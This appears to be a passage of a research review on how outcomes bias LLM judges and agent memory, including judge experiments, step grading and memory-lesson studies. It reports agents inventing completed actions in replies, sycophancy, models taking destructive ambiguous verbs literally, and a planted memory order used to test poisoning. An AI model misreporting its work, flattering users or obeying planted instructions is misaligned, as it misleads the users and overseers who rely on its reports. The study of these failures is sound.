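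Five judges graded the runs. The first was a program with eight fixed rules. The second and third both used the model Qwen2.5 14B. The second, the reply-only judge, read the customer's request and the final reply and decided whether the agent had handled the case well. The third, the step judge, read the whole run and had to check each step. The fourth was a majority vote over three answers from the step judge, and the fifth was a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, given the same task as the step judge.

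| Fault | Right refund or referral in the end? | Final reply changed? | Flagged by reply-only judge | Flagged by step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | Always | No | 34% to 76% | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | Always | No | 34% to 76% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Only for full-price refunds | No | 34% to 76% | 100% |
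| Refunds an unauthorised amount | Never | No | 34% to 76% | 100% |
| Stops before acting | Never | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Always | Yes | 50% | 18% |

The reply-only judge cannot have detected any of the first four faults, because its prompt was exactly the same as for the clean run. It appears to detect a good share of them, for which Mohammadi gives a range, because it also flagged many clean runs, including 13 of the 17 ordinary full-price refunds. If someone removes the eligibility check from one of those 13 runs, the judge receives the same reply and flags it again, and a conventional test counts this as a detected fault.

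Mohammadi avoids the mistake by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

**paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged**

The reply-only judge's paired score is zero for each of the first four faults, 66 percentage points (100 − 34) when the agent stops early, and 16 points (50 − 34) for the invented promise. The step judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, so its paired scores equal its detection rates.

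Dividing the faults by their consequences does not solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or referral and 45% of those that did not. This gap does not show outcome bias or skill at spotting harmful faults, because 55 of the judge's 105 flags on harmful faults were on runs whose prompts were identical to the clean ones. After pairing, the two rates fall to 39 and 5 points, and both come entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

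A detection rate can be misleading without a false-alarm rate. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so it detected 99% of the faulty runs but could not tell them from clean ones. Oddly, it also named the right step in 222 of its 297 correct flags. The majority vote cost three times as much as a single answer from the step judge and was not measurably better.

When faults are rare, a judge with a high false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. If 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the reply-only judge's alarms would be real. The step judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, only 55% of its alarms would be real.

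The reply-only judge's prompt did not contain the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. A more capable model would do no better with the same prompt.

### What the judge sees and what it has to check

The reply-only judge and the step judge also received different instructions, so Mohammadi ran another experiment in October 2026 that varied the view and the instruction separately. The table gives paired discrimination, in percentage points, for the four faults that leave the reply unchanged.

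| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the request and reply | 0 | 0 |
| Sees every step | 69 | 100 |

Judges needed to see the steps, but the instruction also mattered. The judge in the lower left cell saw the whole run but was instructed to report a fault only if the reply gave it a reason to. It still flagged every refund that lacked the eligibility check or had the wrong amount. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 runs with an invented product code, and only 6 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy.

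The 31-point loss therefore comes from asking the judge about the reply, not from hiding the fault. It isn't outcome bias either, because a judge that ignores a harmless wrong lookup is following its instruction. If anything, the judge was stricter about the process than the prompt required.

This experiment also shows how unstable unpaired rates are. In a rerun of the original reply-only prompt on a newer version of the model-serving software, the judge's detection rates for the four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The prompts had not changed, and paired discrimination was zero both times.

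Skipping the eligibility check comes close to a test of outcome bias, because the same fault leads to the right refund when the customer is owed the full price and the wrong one when the shop may keep a restocking fee. The step judge flagged all 50 of these runs, so the result made no difference to its verdict. But the fault was easy for this judge to find, and a bad result could not raise a detection rate that was already 100%. Grades on a scale would be more informative than a verdict of faulty or clean.

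The invented promises were a different kind of failure, because the fault was visible and the judge usually still missed it. In one run, the reply ended by saying that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but the record showed no cancellation. The step judge reviewed all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure. Mohammadi used four different promises. The step judge flagged one of them, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

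Mohammadi also used Qwen2.5 14B as the agent in 60 runs. The rule checker or the final result revealed a fault in 13 of them, and in every case the agent had stopped too early. A judge that saw all the steps and had to check each one caught only 6 of the 13. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the case was resolved.

A message that sounds like success may have influenced the judge, but these runs have no matching versions with a different reply to test this. The judge may also have failed to notice that the necessary action was missing. It was the same model as the agent, so it may have shared the agent's misunderstanding of the procedure.

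### Grading every step of a long run

The support-desk runs had about six steps, but an agent that operates a computer may need hundreds. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can grade such runs step by step. Its benchmark has 305 computer tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals that an agent must complete in order. People labelled every step of an agent's run on each task, producing more than 67,000 labels.

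The judge received the entire run in one request, including the ending and up to hundreds of screenshots. For each step, it had to identify the agent's subgoal and assess whether the subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress toward it and whether the step completed it. The table shows how closely GPT-5.6 Sol, the best judge, matched the human labels, and how closely two people working independently matched each other. The measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives "yes" and "no" labels equal weight, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the more common label.

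| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising success but much worse at recognising progress. This difference was even larger for the cheapest judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 93.3 on completion and 52.8 on progress. The judges had trouble assessing the steps themselves. They were given every step and prompted about each one, so neither hidden faults nor a prompt limited to success can explain the weak progress scores.

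Some of the questions are hard to answer. Wang and colleagues mention a step that adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether that is progress. Feasibility is also hard to judge, because a menu option can seem not to exist until somebody finds it. People marked 15.3% of the cases as infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol marked 5.1% at its highest reasoning effort and 9.7% with reasoning switched off.

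A judge biased by a failed ending would presumably call too many of the earlier subgoals infeasible. The actual errors were in the opposite direction, with too few subgoals called infeasible, so they don't look like a simple reaction to failure.

Good step grades are still useful because a successful run can include a lot of wasted work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A judge that grades only the final state would give this run full marks. That grade is correct if the user only wants the finished file, but not if it is meant to help developers make the agent more efficient.

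*OSWorld-Pro* cannot show whether a run's ending influenced the step grades, because Wang and colleagues did not vary the ending. The model's agreement with human annotators does not settle this either, because the annotators also worked through the whole run and knew how it ended. If success made useless steps look productive to both them and the model, the bias would raise their agreement. A judge shown only one step at a time could not be influenced this way, but the human labels it had to match might still contain the bias.

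## How lucky and unlucky outcomes shape an agent's next decision

Unlike a court, which judges an act after the harm (ex post), an AI agent has to act on an instruction before any outcome exists (ex ante). An agent asked to export last night's sales records cannot overestimate how foreseeable a failure was, because the export hasn't happened yet. The outcomes of earlier runs can still influence it through feedback in the same session or notes in its memory.

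Many agent systems keep such notes. After a run, a model writes a short lesson from the record, and the system adds it to the prompts of later runs. ReasoningBank, a published method of this kind, gives the model one instruction for writing lessons after a success and another after a failure. These systems are meant to learn from results, which usually makes sense. But results also depend on luck, and a lesson written after a sound decision failed by chance could discourage the agent from making that decision again. In October 2026, Nakayashiki tested whether this happens.

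### A choice between two tools

Nakayashiki built 256 synthetic "worlds". Each has a routine task, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, and two tools that can do it. The tools cost the same and differ only in reliability. A log gives each tool's results over its last 180 to 365 runs, with success rates of 80% to 93% for the better tool and 50% to 70% for the worse one. If a run fails, someone has to do the task by hand.

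In each world, a script first produces the record of a previous run. An agent reads the log and calls either the better tool (a good decision) or the worse one (a bad decision). The run then succeeds or ends in a temporary error, such as a service that is briefly unavailable. Nakayashiki assigned the results, so every world contains all four combinations of decision and result, and the successful and failed runs with the same decision form a matched pair.

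Next, a model reads one of these records and writes a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instructions with two small changes. Finally, a new session of the same model receives the task again, along with the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and names the tool it will call first.

The memory item varies between sessions and can be the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same decision with the opposite result, or a true but irrelevant note. Sessions with the same previous result contain the same information apart from this item, so a consistent difference in the models' choices comes from it. Nakayashiki published the plan before the experiment and collected 90,084 valid answers from 11 models.

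One sample world shows why a single failure should not change the choice. The task is to export sales records, and the tools are Ellery and Zanric.

| | Ellery | Zanric |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 202 of 240 (84.2%) | 145 of 240 (60.4%) |
| Log plus one more failure of Ellery | 202 of 241 (83.8%) | 145 of 240 (60.4%) |
| Log plus one more success of Zanric | 202 of 240 (84.2%) | 146 of 241 (60.6%) |

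Ellery fails in about one run in six, so a failure is not unusual. If its reliability is stable, it would have to fail 95 times in a row before its success rate dropped below Zanric's. An agent that switches to Zanric after one failure raises the chance of another manual rerun from 16% to 40%.

### Bad luck carried over, but good luck hardly did

The table shows how often the fresh sessions chose the worse tool, averaged over the 11 models.

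| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Lesson from the opposite result | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Nakayashiki's main measure is how much more the result of the previous run matters when the memory item is a lesson and not the irrelevant note. For the good decision, this is

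**(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points**

with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 12.6.

The failure and the lesson each had little effect alone, but together they led sessions to choose the worse tool more often. Sessions that read about the failure alongside an irrelevant note chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time, so the models were good at treating a single failure as bad luck when they could see the log. Sessions that read the same failure lesson after a success of the better tool chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time.

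As in Baron and Hershey's experiments, only the result varied, but no model rated the earlier decision. The experiment therefore measures how the result affects a later choice, not outcome bias in the usual sense.

A lucky success with the worse tool barely affected later choices. By the same measure, the effect was 0.2 points, with an interval of −0.1 to 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to showing an effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

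The writing instructions may be one reason for the difference. The instruction after a failure is to work out why the run failed and how to prevent another failure, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. After a lucky success, the log still shows that the other tool is better. The scripted decisions may also matter, because the agent that picks the better tool cites the tool's reliability, while the agent that picks the worse one gives no reason. Nakayashiki did not test these explanations.

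### When a failure may be a sign of a fault

Switching tools after a failure can be reasonable. If Ellery's server is down, the next run will probably fail too, whatever the log shows about past months. In half of the worlds, the log therefore included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the others. Only the 4.2-point effect is clearly an error. Because the two groups contained different worlds, the comparison doesn't prove that the statement caused the difference.

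How strong would the suspicion of a fault have to be? Suppose a fault makes Ellery fail every time, and that without one it succeeds 84.2% of the time. Zanric is then the better choice if the probability of a fault is above

1 − 60.4 / 84.2 = 28%

An agent that had put this probability at 6% before the failure should now put it at

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.158) = 29%

and switch. Because the log describes the tools as stable for months, 6% may be too high, but it isn't absurd.

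But suspicion of a fault cannot explain the whole result, because the model had the same reasons to suspect one in sessions with the irrelevant note and almost never switched. The lesson added no new observation about the tools, since the model had written it from a run whose result it already knew in the new session.

The agent in this session may have counted the same failure twice. If an agent starts with a 4% suspicion of a fault, one failure raises it to 21%, which is too low to justify switching. If the agent treats the lesson as evidence of a second, independent failure, the suspicion rises to 62%. That mistake would be partly understandable, because the prompt said only that the memory items were saved from earlier runs, not which run each came from. To separate double counting from bad advice, an experiment would need a memory item that restates the failure without recommending anything.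 Nakayashiki calls this the most direct next control.

The lessons suggest another explanation. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that after a failed backup the agent should immediately try the other tool in the same run. That is reasonable advice during a run, but the fresh session applied it to its first choice in a new run, before anything had gone wrong, and picked the worse tool. Lessons by Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4 led to the same kind of mistake. These are selected examples, and Nakayashiki did not count how many lessons took this form.

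### Differences between models and two remedies

Models varied widely around the 11.6% average. Nakayashiki also tested two changes to the writing instructions. The first adds a note on decision quality, instructing the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand and to recommend a different action only if it was not. The second uses the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and allows the writer to report that nothing needs to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

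| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson from neutral instruction | Lesson with decision-quality note | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
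| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

On the main measure, the effect was 35.2 points for Qwen 3.8 Max and zero for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. One lesson Claude Opus 5.5 wrote after a failure recommended keeping the more reliable tool and described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". But good lessons may not fully explain the zeros. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 writes better lessons or is better at ignoring bad ones. Swapping lessons between Qwen and Claude would separate these two explanations.

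Whether a lesson mentions the worse tool does not predict how often the agent switches to it. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of its failure lessons but never chose it in these tests. Grok 4.7 named it in none of its lessons but still switched to it in 10.5% of cases, because when there are only two builders, advice to use "a different equivalent builder" can only mean the worse one.

Resistance to a planted instruction does not predict whether a model will resist its own failure lessons either. In another condition, the memory item was only an order to use the worse tool on every run. Kimi K3 never obeyed in 1,024 answers and Grok 4.7 obeyed only four times, but both were influenced by their own failure lessons. A developer who tests an agent's memory only with planted orders would miss this problem in these two models.

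Both remedies reduced the average effect, but neither worked for every model. Among the six models with the largest effects, the decision-quality note produced a reliable improvement for Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and the neutral instruction did so for all but Mistral. It is unclear which feature of the neutral instruction lowered the average effect, because the instruction both removes the presumption of failure and gives the writer the option of changing nothing.

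The experiment also could not detect one possible drawback, because all the failures were temporary and the better tool always stayed better. If Ellery had really broken down, an instruction that encourages the writer to change nothing might have kept the agent using it. A fair test of either remedy would therefore include some failures that should change the agent's next choice, and check that they still do.

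The figures also don't show how often real agents make this mistake. In each session, the model read a single lesson and named one of two tools, but never ran it. Real agents retrieve several lessons from a large collection and often have no reliable log to compare them with. Nakayashiki deliberately provided a complete log so that the model could check the lesson against the evidence. A lesson might have more influence without such a log, but the experiment didn't test this.

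### Do models lean too heavily on the latest result?

A simpler explanation for switching after a failure would be recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest result. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) found strong evidence of it in two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models and 110 people chose between two options 100 times. After each choice, they saw what they had earned and what the other option would have paid.

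In one task, the safe option always paid 0. The risky option paid 1 point in 90% of rounds and cost 10 points in the rest, for an average of

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

The safe option was therefore slightly better on average, but the risky one won in nine rounds out of ten. People chose the risky option 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%. After a 10-point loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round and then returned to it. The loss affected people for longer. Its effect on them was weakest three rounds later, and then they became more cautious again.

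Horowitz and Plonsky compared these choices with a rule that always picks whichever option paid more in the last round. Over four tasks, the models' choices matched the rule in 78% to 91% of rounds, depending on the model and the prompt format, compared with 67% for people. Repeating the full history in every prompt did not eliminate the pattern, although the models could have used that history to calculate each option's average. One combination, GPT-4o mini in the chat format, matched the rule "keep an option that paid, otherwise switch" more often (88% of rounds) than the last-round rule (78%).

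Experiments with other models found nearly the opposite. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose repeatedly between two planets, one of which gave gold in 75% of visits and the other in 25%. At the least random setting, GPT-4.1 switched planets after 10% of its losses, DeepSeek after 2% and Gemini after 1%. Sticking with the better planet is sensible, but the models stuck with one planet almost as consistently when both gave gold in 25% of visits. They often settled on a planet because of its position in the prompt and a few early wins.

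In a second experiment, the better option changed over time. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 on this task. All three repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. After a loss, DeepSeek switched about 4% of the time, the other two models 21% to 24%, and people in the reference data 49.5%. When the better option changed, DeepSeek kept choosing the old one for 20 to 27 rounds on average, compared with about three for people.

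As with the two tools, a loss in this task can be bad luck or a sign that something has changed. Suppose the better option wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, and an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the two have just swapped. After one loss, the probability of a swap is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

so the agent should stay. After two losses in a row it is 64%, and the agent should switch. A low rate of switching after single losses is therefore not an error in itself. With random changes, Gemini won 136 of 250 rounds, nearly as many as people (137). The clearer fault is DeepSeek's, which barely reacted even to long series of losses.

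The studies used different models and different feedback. Horowitz and Plonsky told the models what the other option would have paid, which gives them an immediate reason to switch, while Wang, Ward and Zhang reported only the result of the chosen option. Newer models may have lost the recency bias, or the bias may depend on seeing the missed payoff, so the 2025 result may not hold for language models in general.

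Recency bias also doesn't explain Nakayashiki's main result, because a model that overreacted to the latest failure would have switched with the irrelevant note too.

### When lessons accumulate

Agents that learn over many tasks can keep reusing a method that happened to work once. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran ReasoningBank and a similar method on web-browsing tasks and read the lessons they produced. In one task, the agent had to check whether a university was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh's airport, but the map website did not show a route. The agent calculated the straight-line distance from coordinates in the page's address, multiplied it by 1.3 and correctly answered yes. It then stored this method as a lesson. The earlier it stored the lesson, the more often later runs retrieved and used it, although the tasks were designed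 for the website's route planner.

In this case, a success spread an inferior method, whereas lucky successes had almost no effect in Nakayashiki's experiment. The difference may be that the browsing agent had no log of hundreds of runs from which to learn that the route planner was better. But this is a single case, with no matched failure to compare it with. The lesson was also sound as written, since it recommended the calculation only when the website fails.

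A wrong grade can have the same effect as bad luck. In another task, the agent correctly answered that the user had spent $0.00 on a certain day. The automatic grader expected "0" and marked the answer wrong. The agent then stored the lesson to look for purchases under other accounts.

Such accidents may help explain why the results of self-improving agents vary so much. On 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across all WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks were in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, and lowered it by 4.5 points in shuffled orders. Ye and colleagues did not measure how much of this came from luck. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory increased the variation in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

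If an agent tested each lesson before storing it, a single lucky or unlucky run would have less influence. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Agents Remember?* that lessons from one run often helped with similar tasks but did harm in tasks that only looked similar, especially when the lessons were broad. Their system tests each new lesson on cases where it should help, cases chosen to expose overgeneralisation, and cases the agent already solves. It stores the lesson only if the gain is large enough and the harm small enough.

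The test also needs enough trials. In the sales example, if each tool were tried only once, Zanric would succeed and Ellery would fail in about 10% of cases (0.604 × 0.158), which would make Zanric look better.

### Choosing a tool is not interpreting an instruction

In Nakayashiki's experiment, the agent knew exactly what the user wanted and only had to pick the more reliable way of doing it. But if a user gives an ambiguous instruction, such as "clear last month's notifications", the agent has to decide whether to archive or delete them, and it can't tell from a log of success rates which one the user meant. The 11.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a chance failure would change an agent's reading of such a request.

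Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that changes only the result of an earlier run and then measures how an agent interprets an ambiguous instruction. The nearest example is another case from Ye and colleagues. A user with a jaw-clenching problem asked the agent to "show me something that could alleviate" it. The task was to find a mouth guard on a shopping website, but the agent gave medical advice and failed. It then stored the lesson that it should ask about symptoms before giving medical guidance. The failure was evidence that the agent had misread the request, rather than bad luck, but the lesson still treated the request as a medical one and only added more questions.

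Two other studies concern related problems. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when an instruction is ambiguous, including instructions that use the verb "clear". Models sometimes took an ambiguous but destructive verb literally and carried it out. The paper also warns against mistaking an accidentally safe outcome for deliberate caution, as an evaluator with outcome bias would. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes how memory can misrepresent a user's wishes even when no success or failure is involved. In one case, an assistant made a suggestion and the user changed the subject, but the memory system stored the suggestion as the user's preference.

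A direct test could adapt Nakayashiki's design to the notifications example. The agent archives the notifications in every version of the earlier run. In one version the job finishes normally, and in another the server crashes for an unrelated reason and the user has to repeat the work. Neither result is evidence of what "clear" meant. A model writes a lesson from each version, and fresh sessions then receive one of the lessons with the same instruction. If sessions given the crash lesson delete the notifications more often than sessions given the lesson from the normal run, a chance failure has changed how the agent interprets the request. A third version, in which the user complains that the notifications should have been deleted, would check that the agent can still learn from a result that shows what the user meant.

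## Instructions and procedures meant to remove the effect

A remedy for hindsight or outcome bias can add a warning to the evaluator's instructions, prescribe a way of reasoning, or hide the outcome from the evaluator. Warnings are the easiest to add, but they have done little to reduce the bias in people. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the ending, their answers still shifted toward it almost as much as they did without that instruction. In the drawbridge case, a judge's warning made no real difference to the mock jurors.

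### Giving reasons for what did not happen

Explaining how the other outcomes could have come about helps people more. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave clinicians a patient's symptoms, several competing diagnoses such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and then the correct one. Some of the clinicians also had to give a reason each diagnosis might be true, which reduced their hindsight bias but did not eliminate it.

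The likely explanation is that an outcome brings to mind the facts that fit it, and people stop searching once they have one good explanation. Arguing for another diagnosis reminds them of the facts that pointed elsewhere. The method can backfire if people have to find too many reasons. Someone who struggles to think of ten ways the case could have gone differently may conclude that the outcome was inevitable, so Roese and Vohs recommend asking for only two or three.

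The kind of alternative also matters. Thinking that a losing tennis player could have won makes her defeat seem less inevitable. Thinking that she would have won if she had trained harder can have the opposite effect, because it supplies a satisfying cause for the defeat. A model judge should therefore be asked how the same decision could have turned out differently, not what the decision maker should have done instead. It is uncertain whether this would help a model, since Jhang's ignore instruction was only to set the outcome aside. The human limit of two or three reasons may not apply to models, which can write ten almost as readily as two.

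### How far prompts went against other biases

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested two one-sentence remedies on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long outdated. The models compared pairs of answers to a question, using prompts designed to induce one of six biases. One remedy named the bias and told the model to be aware of it, and the other told the model to answer as most people would.

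A warning that named the bias worked best when the prompt included a claim that most people preferred a particular answer. GPT-3.5 chose the answer described as popular in 52% of pairs without the warning and 26% with it. GPT-4's rate fell from 21% to 14%. Telling GPT-3.5 to answer like the majority raised its rate to 96%.

The same kind of warning did not reduce the effect of answer order. GPT-4 chose by position in 15.2% of pairs without the warning and 15.3% with it, and only the balance between the first and second positions changed. The six biases did not include hindsight or outcome bias. An outcome reported in one sentence resembles the claim about popularity, since the model can identify the sentence and discount it, but there is no single sentence to discount when the outcome has shaped a whole medical record.

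*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested longer instructions on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The models read simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, shown in either order. In about half of the trials, the model also rated guilt after the first part. The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating part came last. This difference should be zero, because the evidence is the same in both orders.

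| Judge | Effect of order with one final rating | Effect of order with an earlier rating as well |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Bessis and colleagues then tried three changes to the models' instructions, with 720 trials for each model and prompt. The first cast the model as an impartial legal expert, the second told it to take its time and reason carefully, and the third told it to be ready to justify its rating with details of the case. The instruction to reason carefully lowered GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, but did not reliably change GPT-5.2's. The instruction to be ready to justify the rating raised GPT-5.2's effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. The expert role did not reliably change the effect in either model. Real expertise does not dependably protect people against hindsight bias either. Roese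 and Vohs cite an early meta-analysis that linked expertise to a smaller bias and a later, larger one that found no relation.

These remedies were mild. No prompt mentioned the order of the evidence, and the models had to reply with only a number, so GPT-4o could not write out the careful reasoning it was supposed to do. Instructions aimed at a specific error can achieve more. Nakayashiki's two remedies for drawing lessons from chance failures did so on average, though not in every model.

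### Telling a model to ignore information, or asking a copy that never had it

A researcher can send a case to a fresh model session without the outcome, whereas a person who already knows the outcome can only imagine not knowing it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared withholding information in this way with telling the model to ignore it. Their experiments with GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, concern race, gender and sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user.

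The first experiment had 65 scenarios in which somebody must decide about a person, for example whether to approve a loan, and "yes" is always the favourable answer. Each came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. The measure is the distance between a model's informed answer and its own blinded answer:

**distance = | ln(odds of "yes" with race and gender) − ln(odds of "yes" without them) |**

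A distance of 1.34 means the information multiplied or divided the odds by about 3.8. That would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 79% or 21%.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full scenario, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Question what it would have decided if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
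| A redacted version in the same conversation, with the request to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| The answer of a blinded copy | below 1.34 | below 3.85 |

Every instruction moved the models further from the decisions they made when they really lacked the information. Asking what the model would have said if it had not known, the question most like a hindsight experiment, moved them furthest. A large distance does not always mean a different decision. For example, a distance of 3.85 corresponds to multiplying the odds by 47, which only raises a 99.9% chance of "yes" to 99.998%.

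The instructions reduced the average favouritism towards particular groups, although both models still favoured Black applicants under all three. Favouritism can fall even as the answers move further from the blinded model's. Suppose the blinded model approves a loan with a probability of 50%, and the informed model approves it with a probability of 55% for women and 50% for men. If an instruction raises both to 90%, the gap disappears, but both answers are now 40 points from the blinded one. Similarly, the instruction to ignore race and gender made both models more inclined to say "yes" overall.

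Instructions could also reverse a bias. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 on the logarithmic scale. When told to estimate what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time. When told not to discriminate, the models almost never used it. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but when it had been told to ignore them, a third of its calls still contained a gendered pronoun.

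The good result in the last row of the table comes from a separate test in which the researchers wrote the redacted prompt themselves and showed the model its copy's answer to it. Both models mostly adopted that answer, and no reliable bias for or against any group remained. This shows that a correct blinded answer helps, but not that models can be relied on to get one themselves.

### When the informed model can overrule its copy

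In the sycophancy experiment, the models read both sides of 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and had to choose a side. Each account was labelled as the user's in one version and the opponent's in another, and nothing else changed. Without further instructions, labelling an account as the user's raised the log-odds of siding with it by 16.10 in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1. Qwen's increase stayed above 11 under every instruction. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most instructions, but when it was told not to be sycophantic, the user's label lowered the log-odds by 5.94.

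A blinded copy of each model read the same accounts with random letters in place of "my side" and "their side". Qwen followed its copy's verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Both models did so more often when the copy had sided with the user than when it had not (83% versus 76% for GPT-4.1). Some sycophancy therefore remained, though much less than with instructions alone.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had seen the unbiased answer. The evidence doesn't establish that they did this knowingly, because a model that treats its copy's verdict as one consideration among several would produce the same pattern. Either way, a user who wants the blinded answer is safer using it directly than passing it to an informed model for a final decision.

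### What carries over to outcomes

When the information to be ignored is an outcome, the blinded copy is the same as the foresight condition. In the flood case, the copy would receive the story up to the start of the season and rate Ms Russel's decision without seeing either ending. This comparison can also reveal errors that a test with only the two endings would miss. A model told to ignore the result might rate a decision 4 after both success and failure, but 7 when given no result. The outcome effect would then be zero, even though the instruction had not restored the original judgement. A test of an ignore instruction should therefore include the version without an outcome and compare answers case by case.

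The sizes of these effects can't be generalized, because both models are old and answered in one word without reasoning first. When told to set the outcome aside, the newer models Jhang tested came much closer, on average, to their foresight estimates, so an instruction may work better against knowledge of the outcome than it did against race and gender.

An applicant's race should not affect a loan decision, so the answer given without knowing the applicant's race is the standard for correctness. An outcome, however, can be evidence. Hiding it is appropriate when judging whether the surgeon's patient was right to agree to the operation, but not when deciding whether to let the surgeon operate again.

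### Grading one agent run in stages

A developer can apply blinding to a model judge by having it grade the decision first and revealing the result only afterwards. Take the spare-part run in which the agent chose the most reliable supplier, but the part came on Monday instead of by Friday. A staged procedure for this run could look like this:

1. A program cuts the record directly after the order. This removes the delivery notice, the final message to the user and any label, such as "failed", that the system attached later.
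2. In a fresh session, a judge reads the request, the supplier records and the order. It grades the choice from 0 to 10 and gives its reasons. Suppose the grade is 9. The program stores it.
3. In another fresh session, a judge reads the complete run. It reports whether the part arrived on time and whether the later entries point to a mistake that the agent had already made when it ordered. It does not see the stored grade or give a new one.
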